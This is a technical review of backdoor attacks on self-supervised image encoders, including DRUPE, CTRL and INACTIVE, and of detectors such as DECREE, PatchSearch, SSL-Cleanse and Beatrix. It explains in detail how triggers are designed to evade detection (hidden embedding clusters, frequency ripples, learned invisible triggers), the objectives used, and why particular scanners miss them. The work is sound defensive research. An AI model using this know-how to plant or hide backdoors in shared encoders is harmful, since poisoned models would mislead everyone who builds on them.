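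Tao and colleagues built DECREE-Wass, a stronger version of DECREE, to make use of the remaining distance. It searches for a small patch that makes embeddings cluster and moves them away from the clean ones by more than twice the distance between two clusters of clean pictures. It detected all ten *BadEncoder* encoders, nine of ten with WB and nine of ten with the length constraint. Against DRUPE, it flagged none of the ten backdoored encoders and none of the ten clean ones, for an accuracy of 50%.

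This is weaker evidence for DRUPE than it looks, because DECREE-Wass adds a requirement to DECREE's search, which can't make the smallest qualifying patch any smaller. If DECREE finds no small patch in an encoder, DECREE-Wass shouldn't find one either, apart from chance differences in the optimisation. It could reduce false alarms, but it is unlikely to catch a backdoor that DECREE misses. A detector that checks for distance without requiring a tight cluster would be a harder test. So would a version of Beatrix applied to earlier layers, since DRUPE's objective constrains only the final embedding.

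### Defenders who know how DRUPE works

Tao and colleagues claim that DRUPE is robust against defenders who know the attack. Such a defender would expect that triggered images gather around a few references and that those sharing a reference might still be very similar. The reported results are consistent with this. The average similarity among triggered images was 0.49 with two references and 0.34 with three, close to the 0.50 and 0.33 that two and three tight groups in unrelated directions would give. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the average stayed at 0.35 with five and ten references, where such groups would give 0.20 and 0.10. Still, a low average doesn't rule out a few dense groups.

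In one test, the defender knows that the attacker used three references, so she sorts her clean pictures into three clusters by their embeddings and runs DECREE on each cluster. Accuracy was 60% on ten clean and ten backdoored encoders, which means DECREE detected two of the backdoored encoders if it raised no false alarms. The problem is that she clusters the pictures by their embeddings without the trigger, and these clusters don't have to match the groups that form once the trigger is present.

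She could also compare how well clean pictures separate into clusters on the suspect encoder and on a clean one, but the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises as clusters become more distinct, averaged 0.112 for backdoored encoders and 0.108 for clean ones. Replacing cosine similarity with straight-line distance in DECREE didn't help either, as its accuracy was 50%.

The most informative test gives the defender something she wouldn't normally have. Tao and colleagues assembled sets of pictures in which a chosen share go to the same reference when triggered, filled the rest with random pictures, and ran DECREE on them:

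| Share chosen to have the same reference | Backdoored encoders flagged |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 10 |
| 40% | 0 of 10 |
| 60% | 2 of 10 |
| 80% | 9 of 10 |

DECREE flagged none of the clean encoders, so its accuracy at 80% was 95%. DRUPE's encoders therefore do contain dense areas that DECREE can find if it starts from the right pictures. The attack's security depends on defenders being unlikely to have those pictures.

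### The odds of drawing the right pictures

Tao and colleagues estimate this probability. They assume three references with equal groups, and a defender who needs 15 pictures from one group to recover a useful trigger. The first picture can belong to any group, and each of the other 14 has a one-in-three chance of matching it:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{14} \approx 2.1\times10^{-7}$$

That is about 2 in 10 million. But the calculation requires all 15 pictures to share a reference, whereas their own experiment had DECREE catching nine of ten encoders at 80%. For 15 pictures, 80% is 12. The paper doesn't calculate the chance that at least 12 of 15 fall into one of three equal groups, but it follows from the binomial distribution:

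$$3\sum_{j=12}^{15}\binom{15}{j}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{j}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{15-j} = \frac{12{,}273}{14{,}348{,}907} \approx 8.6\times10^{-4}$$

This is about 9 in 10,000, roughly 4,000 times the published figure. It may be somewhat too favorable to the defender, because the random pictures that filled up the 80% sets would include some from the same group. If the groups are equal, about a third of those pictures would come from that group, so the true share was nearer 87%, or 13 of 15. The chance of that is about 1 in 10,000. Both figures also assume that a result for mixed sets holds for samples as small as 15.

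A defender can draw more than once. With a 9 in 10,000 chance per draw, she would need about 1,170 draws on average to get a suitable set. If each scan takes 15 to 20 seconds, as Feng and colleagues reported for DECREE, that is five to seven hours of computing. The stricter requirement of 13 pictures raises it to about two days. Either is reasonable for an encoder that many people will use.

She would have trouble recognising the successful draw because she doesn't know which sets are suitable. Tao and colleagues point out that a small set makes it easy to find a patch that works on those few pictures by accident. Thousands of scans give a clean encoder many chances to produce such a patch. She could run the same number of scans on a trusted clean encoder and compare the smallest masks, or try each suspicious patch on new pictures. A real trigger should gather a large share of the new pictures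 into groups, while an accidental patch should mostly fail on them. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on DRUPE.

A negative result wouldn't show that the encoder is clean, because the odds depend heavily on the attacker's choices. With ten equal groups, the chance that at least 12 of 15 pictures share one falls to about 3 in a billion, and DRUPE still had an ASR of 99.0% with ten references. Unequal groups make detection more likely, with a chance of about 1.8% if half of the triggered pictures go to one reference. No term in DRUPE's objective forces the groups to be equal, but a defender can't assume they will be unequal.

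### Searching one cluster at a time

Random draws are necessary only because DECREE asks for a patch that makes all pictures alike. A search could instead look for a patch that moves pictures into a particular region. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, built a scanner on this principle. It sorts unlabelled pictures into clusters by their embeddings, estimating the number of clusters automatically, and then searches for a trigger for every cluster. With mask a as before, each step takes a random picture x_i from the target cluster and a picture x_j from another cluster, stamps the candidate trigger on the second to get x′_j, and lowers

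$$-\cos\big(f(x_i),\,f(x'_j)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert a\rVert_1$$

A parallel search penalises the strength of the change, since a faint trigger can cover the whole picture. SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder if the trigger for one cluster is unusually small or weak compared with the others. The method resembles Neural Cleanse but uses clusters instead of labelled classes. Because it compares clusters with each other, it doesn't need a fixed threshold like DECREE's.

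Zheng and colleagues tested it on 600 clean and 600 backdoored encoders and report an accuracy of 81.3%. Their counts and accuracies imply a detection rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 12%. That false-positive rate is much higher than DECREE's 1.8%, but the backdoors were harder to detect. They came from Saha and colleagues' patch poisoning and from CTRL, the two data-poisoning attacks that DECREE had missed.

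SSL-Cleanse doesn't test DRUPE. In principle its method suits DRUPE better than DECREE does, because the target pictures vary from step to step and the triggered pictures don't have to land on a single point. But the search can only aim at clusters in the defender's pictures. In many of DRUPE's tests, the encoder learned from CIFAR10, which shows animals and vehicles, while the target was a road sign. A defender who scans with CIFAR10 pictures has no road-sign cluster to aim at. The defender would have to guess the attacker's task, as with Neural Cleanse, or hope that the trigger also stands out in some neighbouring cluster.

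### Other encoders and the reviewers' reservations

Most of DRUPE's results come from SimCLR encoders with a ResNet architecture. Tao and colleagues also attacked CLIP's image encoder, using the sentence "A photo of a truck" as the target for zero-shot classification. The ASR was 91.4%, compared with 99.5% for *BadEncoder*, so hiding the triggered images lowered it by about eight points. DECREE didn't detect the backdoor. The similarity among triggered pictures was 0.73, slightly below the 0.75 for clean pictures in the same encoder, and the relative distance was 1.28.

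Here the attack targets a single sentence, so the c² limit applies again. But CLIP's embeddings of ordinary pictures are already similar to each other, so the attacker has much less extra similarity to hide. An average similarity of 0.73 among triggered pictures allows a similarity of up to 0.85 with the target, and a zero-shot classifier will label a picture as a truck as long as its embedding is closer to the truck sentence than to the other nine.

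They also tested DRUPE on a vision transformer (ViT), a newer architecture, trained with Mugs, a more recent self-supervised method. The ASR was 84.0%, DECREE missed the backdoor, and Beatrix had a detection accuracy of 47.75%. Clean accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 80.9% for a clean encoder.

DRUPE is less reliable if the customer changes the encoder. Training the whole network on STL10, rather than only the classifier on top, lowered the ASR from 96.7% to 48.6%. Lighter repairs reduced it less in a test with road signs, where fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 97.2% to 81.2% and fine-pruning, which removes neurons before fine-tuning, lowered it to 85.3%. Both also lowered clean accuracy by five or six points. The ASR also depends on the choice of reference images. With three unrepresentative pictures of the target class, it was 68%, which Tao and colleagues still consider severe because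 an attacker may need to succeed only once.

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but published three reservations. They found the attack similar in spirit to AdvEmbed, differing mainly in its move to self-supervised encoders. They noted that the experiments covered only images. They also considered SimCLR and ResNet somewhat dated, and the transformer test too limited to show whether DRUPE works on recent encoders. Tao and colleagues replied that AdvEmbed leaves triggered images crowded together and that DECREE detects it every time, which the table above supports. The concern about newer encoders remains, particularly since the ASR fell by more than ten points in the one transformer test.

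### Tests by other researchers

Several papers from other groups have since used DRUPE to evaluate their defences, including *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) and *BackdoorIDS* (2026). *DeDe* (2024) describes it as stealthier than its predecessors and able to bypass DECREE. *DEFUSE* (2026) provides the clearest outside confirmation, reporting an ASR of 99.8% for DRUPE and a recall of 0.1% for DECREE. The detector introduced in *DEFUSE* reached a recall of 80.2%.

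Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, reproduced DRUPE with its official code and looked for the backdoor in the downstream classifier. They started from the detector MMBD. For each class, MMBD searches for the input that the classifier assigns to that class by the widest margin. A backdoored class should stand out because the trigger adds to its margin, but MMBD detected only 4% of the DRUPE backdoors.

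A class can also have a wide margin because its real features are distinctive, which can mask the trigger's contribution. Yang and colleagues therefore learn each class's real features from a few clean labelled images and penalise inputs that resemble them. This should leave a clean class with a small margin, while a backdoored class keeps the part of its margin that comes from the trigger. With this change, detection rose to 60% for DRUPE and from 0% to 40% for the original, supervised form of AdvEmbed.

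The 60% comes from only five backdoored classifiers, with two reference inputs for each and five runs of the detector per model. Yang and colleagues don't report false positives for classifiers built on clean encoders, though in their supervised CIFAR10 tests the modified detector correctly passed 96% of clean models. Still, the result suggests that a backdoor hidden among clean embeddings can become detectable again once a classifier has learned its decision boundaries. A defender can use this only if she has labelled images and her task includes the attacker's target class.

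## CTRL and the limits of searching for patches

A trainer who still has the training images can search them for poisoned ones without labels or a guess at the attacker's target. PatchSearch, from *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, does this for patch triggers and doesn't need any images known to be clean. It relies on the patch largely determining an image's embedding despite covering little of the image (about 5% in the tests). Poisoned images therefore tend to have embeddings close to each other.

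### Cutting, pasting and counting

The search has five steps:

1. The defender trains an encoder on the whole suspect dataset, poison included, and sorts the pictures into 1,000 groups by their embeddings.
2. For a given picture, she finds the part that did most to place it in its group. Grad-CAM, a standard method for explaining classifiers, draws a heat map of this. There is no classifier here, so the centres of the groups stand in for classes. She cuts out the square window with the most heat, 60 × 60 pixels by default.
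3. She pastes the cut-out onto 1,000 test pictures and counts how many of them move into the group it came from. This count is the picture's poison score. The test pictures lie close to the centres of their own groups, so an ordinary cut-out should rarely move them.
4. She scores two random pictures from each group, drops the quarter of the groups whose best scores are lowest, and repeats this until no groups are left.
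5. She pastes the cut-outs from the 20 top-scoring pictures onto random training pictures and trains a small classifier to tell these from untouched ones. She then deletes every training picture that the classifier flags and trains the final encoder on the rest.

Dropping groups reduces the number of pictures PatchSearch has to score. The first round scores 2,000 and each later round about three quarters as many as the one before, for a total of 8,000, or 6% of a dataset of 127,000. PatchSearch also uses a classifier because ranking pictures by score alone gave poor precision in some cases. Some of the "untouched" pictures in the classifier's training data contain the real trigger, so PatchSearch leaves out the highest-scoring tenth to reduce this noise.

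### Results on patch poisoning

The designers tested PatchSearch on the attack by Saha and colleagues, using the same 100-class ImageNet subset and the same ten target-trigger pairs. Recall is the share of poisoned images that the search removes, and precision is the share of removed images that were poisoned.

| Encoder | Poison rate | Recall | Precision | ASR with no defence | ASR after PatchSearch |
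|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, ResNet18 | 0.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 42.0% | 0.7% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 0.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 1.0% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% |

An encoder trained on clean data has an ASR of about 0.5% in these tests, so very little of the backdoor remains. Precision is near 50%, but poisoned pictures are so rare that this corresponds to a false-positive rate of only 0.4% to 0.9%. PatchSearch also compares well with the imitation defence of Saha and colleagues. Against the same attack, it left 50 false positives, compared with 38 for the imitation defence, but it needed no clean pictures and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point rather than more than five.

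On a dataset with no poison, PatchSearch deleted about 6,000 pictures, or 5%, several times as many as it wrongly deleted from the poisoned datasets. The search always produces 20 top-scoring cut-outs, and if none contains a trigger, the classifier learns to recognise some ordinary piece of a picture. A defender therefore can't tell from the deletions whether anyone poisoned her data. She has to look at the top-scoring pictures herself, and a trigger is easy to spot if they all carry the same odd square.

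The search also works only if the encoder has learned the backdoor strongly enough. With MoCo v2 on a ResNet18, the attack had an ASR of 14.2%, but the backdoor was too weak for PatchSearch to find the poison. The designers got around this by searching with a MoCo v3 encoder and then training the MoCo v2 encoder on the cleaned dataset, which lowered the ASR to 0.8%. A defender should therefore search with an encoder that is easy to backdoor, even if she plans to release a different one.

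PatchSearch worked best with windows close to the trigger's true size of 50 × 50 pixels, which a defender wouldn't know. The defender can try several sizes and keep the one whose scores vary most relative to their mean, because a badly chosen window gives most images similar scores. This rule picked the best size in every case tested.

Tests by other groups also show that PatchSearch weakens patch backdoors, but they differ on how many clean pictures it removes. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024), it reduced the ASR to 1.68% for the original attack and about 2.4% for two variants in which the attacker has no labels. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) reran the official code and found a recall of 84.4% but a precision of only 5.4% at a poison rate of 0.5%. At 1.0%, recall was 99.0% and precision 20.9%, which on a dataset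 of this size means deleting nearly 5,000 clean pictures. That paper proposes a competing method, so its researchers had no reason to tune PatchSearch carefully, but the gap in precision is too large to dismiss on that basis.

### A trigger made of ripples

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CTRL, an attack that takes a different approach to poisoning. A picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, computes the strength of each. CTRL slightly strengthens a few of these waves in some pictures of the target class. It changes only the colour, not the brightness, because people barely notice small changes in colour. This adds a faint ripple over the whole picture.

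Contrastive training crops and recolours every picture, which often destroys a patch. When Li and colleagues fixed the older attack's patch in a corner, the attack's ASR fell to chance level. A ripple repeats across the picture, so every crop contains some of it, although enlarging the crop stretches it. Changing the contrast, saturation or hue of the whole picture alters the ripple's strength or tint but doesn't remove it. Greyscale conversion is probably an exception, since it discards colour. The training in these tests converted one view in five, so about 64% of pairs would still have the ripple in both views.

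Li and colleagues explain the backdoor with a simplified model. Let r be the trigger and x a picture of the target class, and suppose that the embedding of the poisoned picture x* is a mixture, (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r), where α is the trigger's share. With a plus sign for the second view, the similarity that training maximises is

$$f(x_*)^{\top}f(x_*^{+}) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+}) + \alpha^2 f(r)^{\top}f(r^{+}) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big(f(x)^{\top}f(r^{+})+f(r)^{\top}f(x^{+})\big)$$

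The first two terms are high in any well-trained encoder if the trigger survives the augmentations. Training can then raise the total only through the last term, which pulls the trigger's embedding towards the target class. From this they derive a lower limit on the expected similarity between a triggered picture of another class and a picture of the target class:

$$\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

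where ε measures how far the two views are from perfect alignment.

The derivation proves less than it seems to. It treats f(x), f(r) and their mixture as vectors of length 1, but a mixture of two such vectors has length 1 only if they are identical, so the conclusion that the encoder maps the trigger to the target class is nearly built into the assumptions. The experiments are more convincing. As the trigger got stronger, the share of target-class pictures among a triggered picture's nearest neighbours rose to 100% and then fell back towards zero, and the ASR also rose and then fell, with a lag.

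### How strong and how faint

The table shows ASRs for CTRL and for the patch attack of Saha and colleagues, both at a poison rate of 1%:

| Dataset | Attack | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | CTRL | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR10 | Patch | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR100 | CTRL | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR100 | Patch | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
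| ImageNet-100 | Patch | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |

CTRL did better in every setting, and clean accuracy stayed within about a point of the clean encoders'. But a poison rate of 1% is demanding, because it means poisoning the entire target class in CIFAR100 and ImageNet-100, and a tenth of it in CIFAR10. With SimCLR on CIFAR10, cutting the rate to 0.1% lowered the ASR by 61 points. The patch results are also weaker than in the PatchSearch tests, perhaps because Li and colleagues shrank the ImageNet images to 64 × 64 pixels.

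The ASR of at least 99% claimed in the paper's abstract requires a stronger ripple during the attack than in the training pictures. In one experiment, making the attack ripple several times stronger raised the ASR from 36% to 99%. (Another table gives 67.3% for what looks like the same starting point, so results may vary a lot between runs.) The table above already uses a stronger ripple for the attack than for the poison. The stronger ripple doesn't help anyone who screens the training data, because the dataset contains only the fainter version.

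Li and colleagues support the claim of invisibility with example pictures. They write in the text that the trigger is invisible even when magnified 20 times, but in the caption of the same figure they write that the magnification makes it evident.

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (Yue, Liang and colleagues, 2022) tests a similar attack on SimCLR and MoCo v2 encoders trained on poisoned CIFAR10, and reports ASRs above 90% on three downstream tasks. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between original and poisoned images was 24.1 decibels for CIFAR10 and 26.9 for STL10, which corresponds to typical pixel errors of about 16 and 11 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. These changes are small but not tiny, so the attack relies on viewers not noticing this kind of change.

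The ripple is faint, so noise can mask it. Li and colleagues added random noise to the training images and found that CTRL withstood moderate amounts. Stronger noise cut the ASR to 16% and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.1 points. They point out that a defender wouldn't know how much noise to add, but she could err on the high side because the loss of accuracy is so small.

### Why a cut-out should miss the ripple

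PatchSearch pastes a window of 60 × 60 pixels onto a test picture of 224 × 224, covering about 7% of it. A window cut from a CTRL picture contains a piece of the ripple, but the rest of the test picture has none. Measured over the whole picture, the ripple then has roughly 7% of its full strength, and CTRL's ASR falls quickly as the ripple weakens. The heat map also cannot narrow the search to one spot, because the ripple is equally present everywhere. If the top-scoring windows show only ordinary content, the final classifier learns to recognise that content instead of the trigger and deletes clean pictures.

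This is an inference from the design, as there appears to be no published test of PatchSearch on CTRL. Training enlarges each crop to fill the frame, whereas PatchSearch leaves its cut-out small and surrounds it with clean pixels. An encoder that recognises the ripple in small training crops, as CTRL requires, may therefore still miss it in PatchSearch's cut-outs. DECREE's score of about 0.23 for CTRL provides indirect support, since it corresponds to a patch three times the area of PatchSearch's window. However, DECREE's patch has to meet a stricter test than PatchSearch's, which only has to make pictures change groups.

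SentiNet, a detector for supervised classifiers, is closer to PatchSearch because it also uses Grad-CAM to find a suspicious region and pastes that region onto other pictures. Yue and colleagues report that their attack bypasses SentiNet. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) did test PatchSearch, but on its own attack, so the results don't show how well PatchSearch detects CTRL. In that test, PatchSearch found about half of the poison and left ASRs of 61.0% and 77.1%.

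More general statements about patch detectors add little evidence. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that methods tuned to compact patches can fail badly on frequency triggers, but gives no measurements. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning* describes DECREE, Beatrix and another detector as relying mainly on visible traits of the trigger, which is doubtful for Beatrix because it works on activations.

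CTRL presumably evades PatchSearch the same way it evades DECREE, by using a trigger outside the detector's scope. Li and colleagues published the attack in October 2022, six months before PatchSearch appeared, and wanted a trigger that would survive augmentation and be invisible to people. The PatchSearch paper acknowledges that the method assumes a patch smaller than the objects in the picture and warns that this may limit it against future attacks, but at least two attacks that don't fit this assumption already existed.

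The attack by Yue and colleagues is harder to classify because it is adaptive with respect to SentiNet but can't have been aimed at PatchSearch, which came later. They designed it to defeat detectors that look for a fixed pattern, naming SentiNet and Neural Cleanse. CTRL adds the same ripple to every picture, whereas their attack sets certain waves to fixed strengths, so the visible change depends on the original picture.

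### Groups without patches

PatchSearch's first step, sorting pictures by their embeddings, doesn't depend on a patch. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, a later paper from CTRL's team, tests whether that step is enough by itself. It first shows that several detectors built for supervised learning miss ripple triggers in SimCLR encoders. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates pictures that the network learns unusually fast, caught 2.4% of the poison when it isolated 1% of the data, compared with 92.8% for the same kind of trigger in a supervised classifier. STRIP, which checks whether a prediction survives when the picture is heavily disturbed, caught 1.1% of triggered pictures at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, about the rate expected by chance.

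Yet the triggered pictures formed a much tighter cluster than any class of clean pictures. The designers therefore tried deleting the densest clusters and retraining the encoder. They used two settings of a fast clustering method, one of which requires more pictures to make up a cluster:

| Poisoned pictures in CIFAR10 | Setting | Poison caught | Clean pictures deleted | Poisoned pictures left | ASR after retraining |
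|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Small clusters count | 96.6% | 10.2% | 17 | 13.3% |
| 500 | Only large clusters count | 80.1% | 0.4% | 100 | 43.8% |
| 2,500 | Small clusters count | 98.8% | 9.8% | 30 | 19.9% |
| 2,500 | Only large clusters count | 97.8% | 0.4% | 55 | 59.8% |

Chance level is about 10%, so the first row is close to a full repair, but the filter also removed a tenth of the clean data. In the last row, the filter caught 97.8% of the poisoned pictures with hardly any false positives, yet the 55 it missed were enough for an ASR of almost 60%. For a filter on training data, the number of poisoned pictures that remain is therefore more informative than the share it catches. Even that number isn't a reliable guide, since 100 remaining pictures did less damage than 55.

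A slower clustering method caught 99.6% of 500 poisoned images and deleted no clean ones, though it took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds. This is the best published result against this kind of trigger, but it comes from one training method on one small dataset, with an attacker who did not try to spread the poison out.

Another method, activation clustering, failed to find the poisoned pictures even though they are densely packed. It splits each class in two and looks for a class that divides cleanly. The ripple pictures sit among ordinary pictures of the target class, so the class doesn't divide cleanly, but they are still packed more tightly than the pictures around them.

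### Looking for the ripple directly

Measuring the waves in an image should reveal a trigger made of them. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, examined eight triggers from attacks on supervised classifiers and found that all of them added fine ripples that natural pictures mostly lack. A patch adds them through its sharp edges, for example, and blending two unrelated pictures adds them by making neighbouring pixels differ more.

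They built a detector by training a network on the wave strengths of clean pictures and of copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. The detector was not trained on any of the eight triggers, yet its average detection rate was 98.5%. Half of the test pictures were clean, so the published accuracies imply a false-positive rate of about 2.3% on CIFAR10, 1.4% on a set of celebrity faces and 12% on German road signs. In a CIFAR10 training set with 500 poisoned pictures, a 2.3% rate would mean losing about 1,100 clean ones, which a trainer could tolerate.

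The detector needs clean pictures similar to the ones it checks. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR10 and ran it on road signs, it caught nearly all the triggers but flagged about 63% of the clean pictures. Retraining on 100 clean road signs and altered copies of them lowered this to about 17%, but detection of blended triggers fell from 96% to 46%. Pictures scraped from the web are very mixed, so someone who trains an encoder on them may have no clean sample that matches.

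An attacker can also choose a trigger without fine ripples. Filtering the ripples out of existing triggers lowered the average ASR to 75.5%. Zeng and colleagues therefore searched for an effective smooth trigger, using the gradients of a trained classifier and removing fine ripples at every step. With a tenth of the training data poisoned, this trigger reached an ASR of 97.25%.

After retraining on pictures with this smooth trigger, the detector had an accuracy of 82.49% on such pictures and caught 89.37% of other filtered triggers on average. Retraining it on a simply filtered trigger didn't generalize to the others, so the defender needs examples at least as subtle as the attacker's. If the defender also uses the retrained detector to screen the training data, the smooth trigger's attack success rate falls to about 18%.

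All of these tests used supervised classifiers, and nobody seems to have published a test of spectral detection on an encoder's training set. CTRL ought to leave a signature, because Li and colleagues hide its ripple among the finer waves. They say coarser waves would work better but be easier to see. But Zeng and colleagues trained their detector on alterations that mostly disturb many waves at once, so it might overlook a small increase in a few colour waves. It's also unclear whether their smooth trigger would work on an encoder, since they designed it using class labels and a classifier.

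Yue and colleagues, who knew of this detector's findings, set each chosen wave only slightly above its average strength in natural pictures, so a detector that examines one picture at a time would detect little unusual. A defender might do better by comparing pictures, because the attack gives the same wave the same strength in every poisoned picture, while its strength varies across natural ones. Several hundred nearly identical values could stand out in a histogram even if each is normal on its own.

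## INACTIVE and other learned invisible triggers

Attacks on supervised classifiers have used invisible triggers for years. WaNet warps a picture slightly. ISSBA uses a neural network to hide a short text in each picture, adding faint noise that differs between pictures. Filter attacks recolour the whole picture, as Instagram's filters do. These triggers work well on supervised classifiers but mostly fail on encoders.

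*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning* measured the failure by putting several such triggers into the *BadEncoder* attack in place of the white square. The table shows ASRs over six combinations of an encoder, trained on CIFAR10 or STL10, and a downstream task. The last row is INACTIVE, the attack that the paper introduces:

| Trigger | Average ASR | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
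| WaNet | 10.9% | 5.2% | 18.0% |
| Xpro2 filter | 21.5% | 5.9% | 42.4% |
| Kelvin filter | 25.9% | 1.2% | 73.0% |
| CTRL's ripple | 29.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| INACTIVE | 99.1% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

In a separate test on Google's ImageNet encoder, ISSBA averaged 11.0% over three tasks and INACTIVE averaged 98.7%.

### Triggers that resemble augmentations

The INACTIVE paper argues that a trigger fails if it resembles one of the augmentations that contrastive training applies to every image, because the encoder has already learned to ignore such changes. As evidence, it reports that a SimCLR encoder struggled to distinguish WaNet images from augmented ones, but it gives no accuracy.

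They also prove a theorem. Let S be the set of augmentations used in training, and call an encoder f perfectly trained if

$$s\big(f(A_1(x)),\,f(A_2(x))\big)=1\quad\text{for every picture } x \text{ and all } A_1,A_2\in S$$

where s is the similarity between two embeddings. The theorem states that nobody can inject a backdoor into such an encoder with a trigger T that belongs to S. The proof takes a few lines. Since T is itself an augmentation, f(T(x)) equals f(A(x)) for every other augmentation A. A triggered ship therefore has the same embedding as any other altered copy of that ship, and can't have the embedding of a truck.

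This is correct as long as the weights stay fixed, but INACTIVE's attacker changes them. The published objective doesn't require the altered encoder f′ to be invariant. The term that preserves clean behaviour compares f′(x) with f(x) for clean pictures, but not for their augmented copies. If the attacker added those copies, the requirements would conflict, because f′(T(x)) would have to match both the ship and the truck. The theorem applies better to data poisoning, since the victim's training keeps encouraging invariance while the poison takes effect.

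Taken literally, the premise also rules out every useful encoder, because it covers all possible pictures and the augmentations include crops. Suppose someone pastes a small crop from a ship picture and another from a truck picture into a third picture. The third picture then shares one crop with the ship picture and another with the truck picture. Under perfect invariance, it must have the same embedding as each of them, so the ship and truck pictures must also have the same embedding. The same argument works for any two pictures if two crops fit side by side, as they do in MoCo and SimSiam, where the smallest crop covers a fifth of the picture. A perfectly trained encoder would therefore map every picture to the same point.

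The designers accept that real encoders are only roughly invariant and argue that the invariance extends to changes that merely resemble the augmentations. Most of the explanation depends on this claim, because SimCLR's augmentations include neither WaNet's warping nor ISSBA's hidden noise.

The measured ASRs only partly support this claim. The two colour filters resemble the augmentations most closely, yet both had a higher average ASR than WaNet. On road signs, the Kelvin filter had an ASR of 73.0% with the STL10 encoder and 2.5% with the CIFAR10 encoder, while CTRL's ripple had 8.2% with STL10 and 98.0% with CIFAR10. Both encoders came from SimCLR, so a difference in augmentations is unlikely to be the reason. It is still plausible that a faint trigger chosen in advance will often fail, because fine-tuning has little response to amplify if the encoder barely reacts to the trigger at the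 start.

### Learning the trigger together with the encoder

INACTIVE doesn't fix the trigger in advance. A generator network takes a picture x and produces a slightly changed version x′, and training alternates between the generator and the encoder. In simplified notation, the generator minimises

$$L = Q-\alpha D-\beta T$$

Q measures how different x′ looks from x, using pixel errors and a model of human perception. It also includes a Wasserstein distance between clean and triggered pictures, an idea that the designers take partly from DRUPE. T is the similarity between the triggered pictures' embeddings and those of the reference inputs, as in *BadEncoder*. D is new, and separates the trigger from the augmentations:

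$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\;\sum_{c\in\{H,S,V,L\}}\big\lVert c(x')-c(\tilde x)\big\rVert_2$$

Here x̃ is an augmented copy of x, and H, S, V and L are hue, saturation, value and lightness. A larger D means the triggered picture's colours differ more from those of the augmented copy. The attacker must know which augmentations the original training used, and the paper assumes she does.

Q keeps x′ very close to x, so x′ can be only slightly farther from x̃ than x is. Hue is an exception because it can jump in nearly grey pixels. D therefore can't grow much, and it probably affects what kind of change the generator makes more than how large the change is.

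In an ablation on the STL10 encoder, the full attack had ASRs of 99.6%, 98.0% and 99.8% on three tasks. Without D they fell to 67.8%, 52.3% and 62.6%, and without T in the generator's loss they fell to 10.2%, 7.5% and 23.4%. Training the trigger towards the target therefore matters most. Separation from the augmentations adds 32 to 46 points, but even without it the learned trigger did far better than WaNet, which had ASRs of 5% to 17% on the same tasks.

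### How well the attack works and how visible it is

INACTIVE barely changes clean accuracy, which averaged 73.1% with the backdoor and 73.0% without. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.95% on CLIP's image encoder and averaged 99.6% over 12 classifiers built on encoders trained with MoCo, SimSiam, BYOL and SwAV. One of these 12, a road sign classifier on a SimSiam encoder, had a clean accuracy of only 29.0%. The paper doesn't give the accuracy for the corresponding clean encoder, so it is unclear whether the backdoor is responsible.

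INACTIVE's triggered images have a reported average structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals of 0.976, where 1 means identical, and a reported average PSNR of 41 decibels. This PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 2 on a 0-to-255 scale, compared with about 6 for CTRL in the same tests.

The average PSNR looks too favourable. The three combinations with a CIFAR10 encoder averaged 35.9 decibels, and the ablation lists 41.8, 43.6 and 25.7 for the three with an STL10 encoder. Together, these would average near 36. The lowest value, 25.7 decibels, corresponds to a pixel error of about 13. Encoders from other training methods averaged 28.4 decibels, an error of about 10.

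In a test with human viewers, INACTIVE had a fooling rate of 49.5%, roughly what guessing would produce, compared with 29.2% for CTRL and 6.4% for the white square. INACTIVE's designers concede that people can still notice slight colour changes.

### Results from five detectors

The INACTIVE paper reports DECREE's normalised mask sizes for six backdoored encoders. They range from 0.15 to 0.39, all above the threshold of 0.1. The paper doesn't report scores for clean encoders, but the clean examples in Feng and colleagues' appendix scored between 0.11 and 0.19. One INACTIVE encoder falls in that range and the other five are above it, so changing the threshold slightly wouldn't help detect them.

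Beatrix flagged none of 500 triggered pictures and 24 of 500 clean ones with the CIFAR10 encoder, and 5 triggered and 24 clean pictures with the STL10 encoder. The same setup caught 499 and 458 triggered pictures from *BadEncoder*, so Beatrix was working properly.

As with AdvEmbed in the DRUPE tests, Beatrix rates the triggered pictures as more normal than clean ones. If it flagged both at the same rate, the chance of it flagging no triggered pictures would be about 2 in 100 billion. This may be because the triggered pictures all lie near one typical picture of the target class, while clean pictures include some unusual ones.

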